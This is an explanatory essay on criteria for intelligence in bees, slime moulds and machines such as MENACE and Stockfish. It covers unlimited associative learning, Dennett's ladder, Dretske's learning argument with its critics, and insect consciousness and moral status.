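Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka distinguish simple association from what they call unlimited associative learning. They propose it as a sign of consciousness, but anyone who wants a stricter learning criterion for intelligence could borrow it. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five marks:

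| Mark | What the animal can do | Evidence in insects |
|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Learn about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing thing with a certain smell | Honeybees and fruit flies learn visual patterns with several features |
| Novel stimuli | Learn about something that meant nothing to it before | The same experiments used patterns new to the insects |
| Second-order conditioning | Learn a new cue from a cue it has already learned | Honeybees and fruit flies do this with smells |
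| Trace conditioning | Link two events with a gap between them | Some, but a smell may linger through the gap |
| Flexible value | Quickly change its response when something becomes better or worse | Wasps switch between learned odours once they have eaten |

The wasps are the ones Hollis and Guillette describe. Birch and colleagues think it credible that honeybees and fruit flies have the whole set of abilities, but stress that this is a conjecture. Researchers had only tested the abilities separately, even in rats.

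"Unlimited" means that an animal has more possible associations than it could form in its lifetime. Suppose, for example, that a bee can distinguish 20 colours, 20 smells, 20 shapes, 20 sizes and 20 textures, which make 3.2 million combinations. At one combination every ten seconds for twelve hours a day, the bee would need about two years to meet them all, but a summer worker lives for about six weeks. MENACE, by contrast, can learn nothing about a position that has no box. It does bridge a time gap in a loose sense, because the beads beside the open boxes record its moves until the game ends.

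By this standard, the bee is intelligent and MENACE is not. The slime mould fails too, because the good evidence for its learning is limited to habituation.

The five marks may not always occur together. Birch and colleagues expect them to, because they depend on some of the same processes, such as holding one pattern in memory while examining another. But pond snails have learned by second-order conditioning with simple tastes, and nobody has shown that they can learn compound patterns. If the marks often occur separately, the line between limited and unlimited learning will depend on how many of them someone decides to require.

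### Dennett's ladder

In two books of the mid-1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett classified creatures by how they find out what works:

- Darwinian creatures have inborn behaviour, and natural selection removes the ones whose behaviour fails.
- Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat those that bring reward.
- Popperian creatures try out actions in their heads first and discard the bad ones. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who remarked that this lets our hypotheses die in our place.
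- Gregorian creatures also use thinking tools they get from others, especially words. Dennett took the name from the psychologist Richard Gregory.

If intelligence starts with the Popperian creatures, neither MENACE nor the slime mould qualifies. MENACE has to lose with a bad move before it can learn to avoid it. The bee can certainly learn by reward, and Dennett thought that many invertebrates could also sort through their options before acting. The bumblebees that rolled a ball directly to a hidden flower may have done this, although memory and a liking for balls could also explain their success. Jumping spiders provide a clearer case. *What is intelligent life?*, by the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, describes some that work out a complicated route to their prey and then follow it even when they can no longer see the prey.

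Stockfish does not fit on the ladder because it examines millions of moves before making one, as a Popperian creature would, but cannot learn from losing a game the way a Skinnerian creature would. Looking ahead and learning are therefore different abilities, and anyone who makes looking ahead the test of intelligence no longer defines intelligence as the ability to learn.

### Dretske on what learning does for the learner

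The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a reason for thinking that learning matters in itself. His argument, from a book of 1988, is about when the meaning of something in an animal's head explains what the animal does. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, sets out its main steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Behaviour consists of an inner state causing some output. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends and the heater comes on.
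2. One can ask what set the behaviour off, and also why that state causes that output and not another. The room got cold, but the strip turns on the heater and not the washing machine because somebody connected it that way.
3. An inner state indicates something if, in normal conditions, it occurs only when that thing is present.
4. In learning, an inner state comes to cause an action because of what it indicates. The state then has the function of indicating that thing. It therefore represents the thing, and can also misrepresent it.
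5. So in learned behaviour, what the state means to the animal helps to explain why the animal acts as it does.
6. In instinct and in simple machines, the connection comes from evolution or a designer, so what the state means to the individual explains nothing.

Suppose two honeybees fly to a blue-violet card. One is new to foraging and has an inborn preference for that colour, and the other found sugar there yesterday. They make the same flight, but on Dretske's account only the second flies there because of what the colour means to it.

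Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, restates the argument as three conditions. An inner state must correlate with something in the environment, the system must learn to produce an output when it is in that state, and the correlation must be part of why it learns this. MENACE seems to meet all three. An open box correlates with a position on the board, the machine learns which move to make when that box is open, and it learns this because the box corresponds to the position.

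Butlin thinks the conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It satisfies the conditions, but its answers have no effect on which picture comes next, and it does not seem to pursue any goal. He therefore adds that a system must learn to do things because of what they make possible later. A program that learned to play Atari video games meets this condition. It estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring, and corrects the estimate after each move using this error:

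error = R + γ × Q(next) − Q(move)

R is the reward just received, Q(move) is the estimate for the move just made, and Q(next) is the estimate for the best move now available. γ (gamma) is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a game-playing program has to fetch a key, which scores nothing, and then open a door, which scores 10. Its value estimates for both steps start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the program adds half of each error to the estimate. The first time it succeeds, its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The second time, the error for fetching the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. The program now gives a positive value to a step that brings no reward itself. Animals do something similar in second-order conditioning.

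Even this addition does not exclude MENACE, whose opening move wins nothing by itself but gains beads if the game ends in a win. So by this argument, both the bee and the matchboxes act on what things mean to them. The slime mould is harder to classify, because getting used to quinine weakens a response it already had, whereas Dretske's account requires learning to connect a state with a new action.

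Dretske denied in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is possible, because he thought nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's own book mentions networks that learn. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, suggests that engineers could give a machine internal states that acquire meaning once it starts to interact with the world.

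The argument also has problems unrelated to machines. Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin mentions the reply that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, but finds it unsatisfying. Ludwig argues that if a person had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain their actions by their reasons. The same point applies to Davidson's copy made by lightning.

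Ludwig also thinks the argument is circular. A state gets its function only once it already causes the action, so the function cannot explain why the state causes the action. The explanation is instead that the state used to occur when, say, the blue card was there. If Ludwig is right, learning creates a useful connection, but the state's meaning does not explain the action, and Dretske has not shown that learned behaviour differs from instinct in the way he wanted.

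Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, adds that it is often unclear what an inner state means. A trained rat presses a bar for food when a light comes on. Its inner state correlates with the light being on, a switch being closed, and food being available if it presses the bar. Stich sees no way to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating.

### Degrees and range

Much of the dispute about matchboxes disappears if intelligence is treated as a matter of degree, as it is in Legg and Hutter's measure and in Chollet's. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, reject the idea of "one cognition" that all animals share, which suggests comparing animals on several abilities instead of on a single scale.

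Comparing abilities shows what each learner can do, but ranking the learners also requires deciding how much each ability counts. Suppose that a bee scores 0.9 at learning colours, 0.9 at finding its way home and 0 at noughts and crosses, while MENACE scores 0, 0 and 0.9. If the three tasks count equally, the bee averages 0.6 and MENACE 0.3. If noughts and crosses counts for 70 per cent and each of the others for 15, the bee gets 0.27 and MENACE 0.63. A slime mould scores 0 on all three tasks, but would do better if the list included crossing a bitter bridge to food. People usually choose the tasks, and Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* notes that the ones they choose for animals tend to suit human strengths.

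The range of things a system can learn depends less than a single score does on the weight given to each task. MENACE can learn one game and a bee can learn many kinds of task, whatever the weights. That range is a better reason than any single score for ranking the bee above MENACE, although someone still has to decide what counts as a different task.

### Intelligence as a judgement

Desmond and Haslam doubt that intelligence is a single thing to measure. They think "intelligence" is a label for a collection of separate traits, such as planning, tool use and communication, that helped our ancestors survive. People apply the label when someone solves a problem in a way they did not expect. Noticing such people was useful because one could learn from them or avoid them. They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but visible only to an observer in the right place.

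On this account, people also see intelligence where a behaviour merely surprises them. California ground squirrels look clever when they chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur, which disguises their scent. They also freeze in front of cars, which looks stupid, although freezing helps them avoid predators that notice movement. A slime mould in a maze looks intelligent until we learn how it finds its way. MENACE might impress an opponent who could not see the beads. A bee can seem more intelligent as we learn more about it, but less so once its behaviour no longer surprises us.

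This explains much about how people use the word, including why chess stopped seeming intelligent once computers had mastered it. It is less convincing about what they are judging. Yerkes noted in 1905 that the people who knew ants and bees best were the most inclined to credit them with a mental life, though they should have been the hardest to surprise. Levin and Resnik agree that judgements about a system depend partly on the observer, but deny that looking complex or unpredictable is evidence of intelligence. They would interfere with the system and see whether it still reaches its goal. Observers' surprise doesn't affect the result of such an experiment, though it may affect whether they call the result intelligence.

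### Consciousness and moral status

None of these responses settles whether a bee feels anything. Romanes took learning as a sign of mind and Loeb took it as a sign of consciousness, but people can learn without being aware of what they are learning about. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, cites experiments on fear in which researchers pair a picture with something unpleasant, such as a mild shock, but show the picture so that people do not consciously see it. People can still come to react to the picture.

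Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore rely on unlimited associative learning. Birch and colleagues argue that this kind of learning requires several abilities that together are enough for consciousness in a living thing, including attention, combining information from different senses, and telling one's own actions from outside events. They predict that people who are unaware of a stimulus will fail at the richer kinds of learning. For example, people might still link an unseen picture with a shock that overlaps with it, but not with one that comes after a gap.

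A failure would not show that an animal lacks consciousness. Molaison was plainly conscious, though the tissue he lost included part of the brain, the hippocampus, where damage makes learning across a gap harder. Birch and colleagues accept this, so they count the marks as evidence for consciousness but don't count missing marks as evidence against it. They also don't apply the marks to machines, since people might build one that learns in this way without the other abilities. Some philosophers reject the approach because they think a conscious being must be able to represent its own mental states, which the five marks do not require.

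Consciousness matters here because many philosophers base moral status, meaning that a being's interests count for their own sake, on the capacity to feel. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. On this view, an insect that feels pain could have moral status even if it has little intelligence, while a chess program that feels nothing has none, however well it plays. Others base moral status on reason or on having goals, which would make intelligence more relevant.

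The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, signed by about 40 researchers in April 2024, says there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It says that where the possibility is realistic, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal. This advice does not depend on how intelligent the animal is.

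Later in 2024, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reported that when they touched one of a bumblebee's antennae with a hot probe, the bee groomed that antenna more than the other. A reflex might explain this, since a frog without a brain will wipe acid off the right patch of skin. In 2025, other researchers reported in *Science* that bumblebees became more willing to approach an ambiguous colour after meeting a bee that had just been given sugar. This resembles the optimism of a person in a good mood, but the experiment cannot show whether the bees felt anything.
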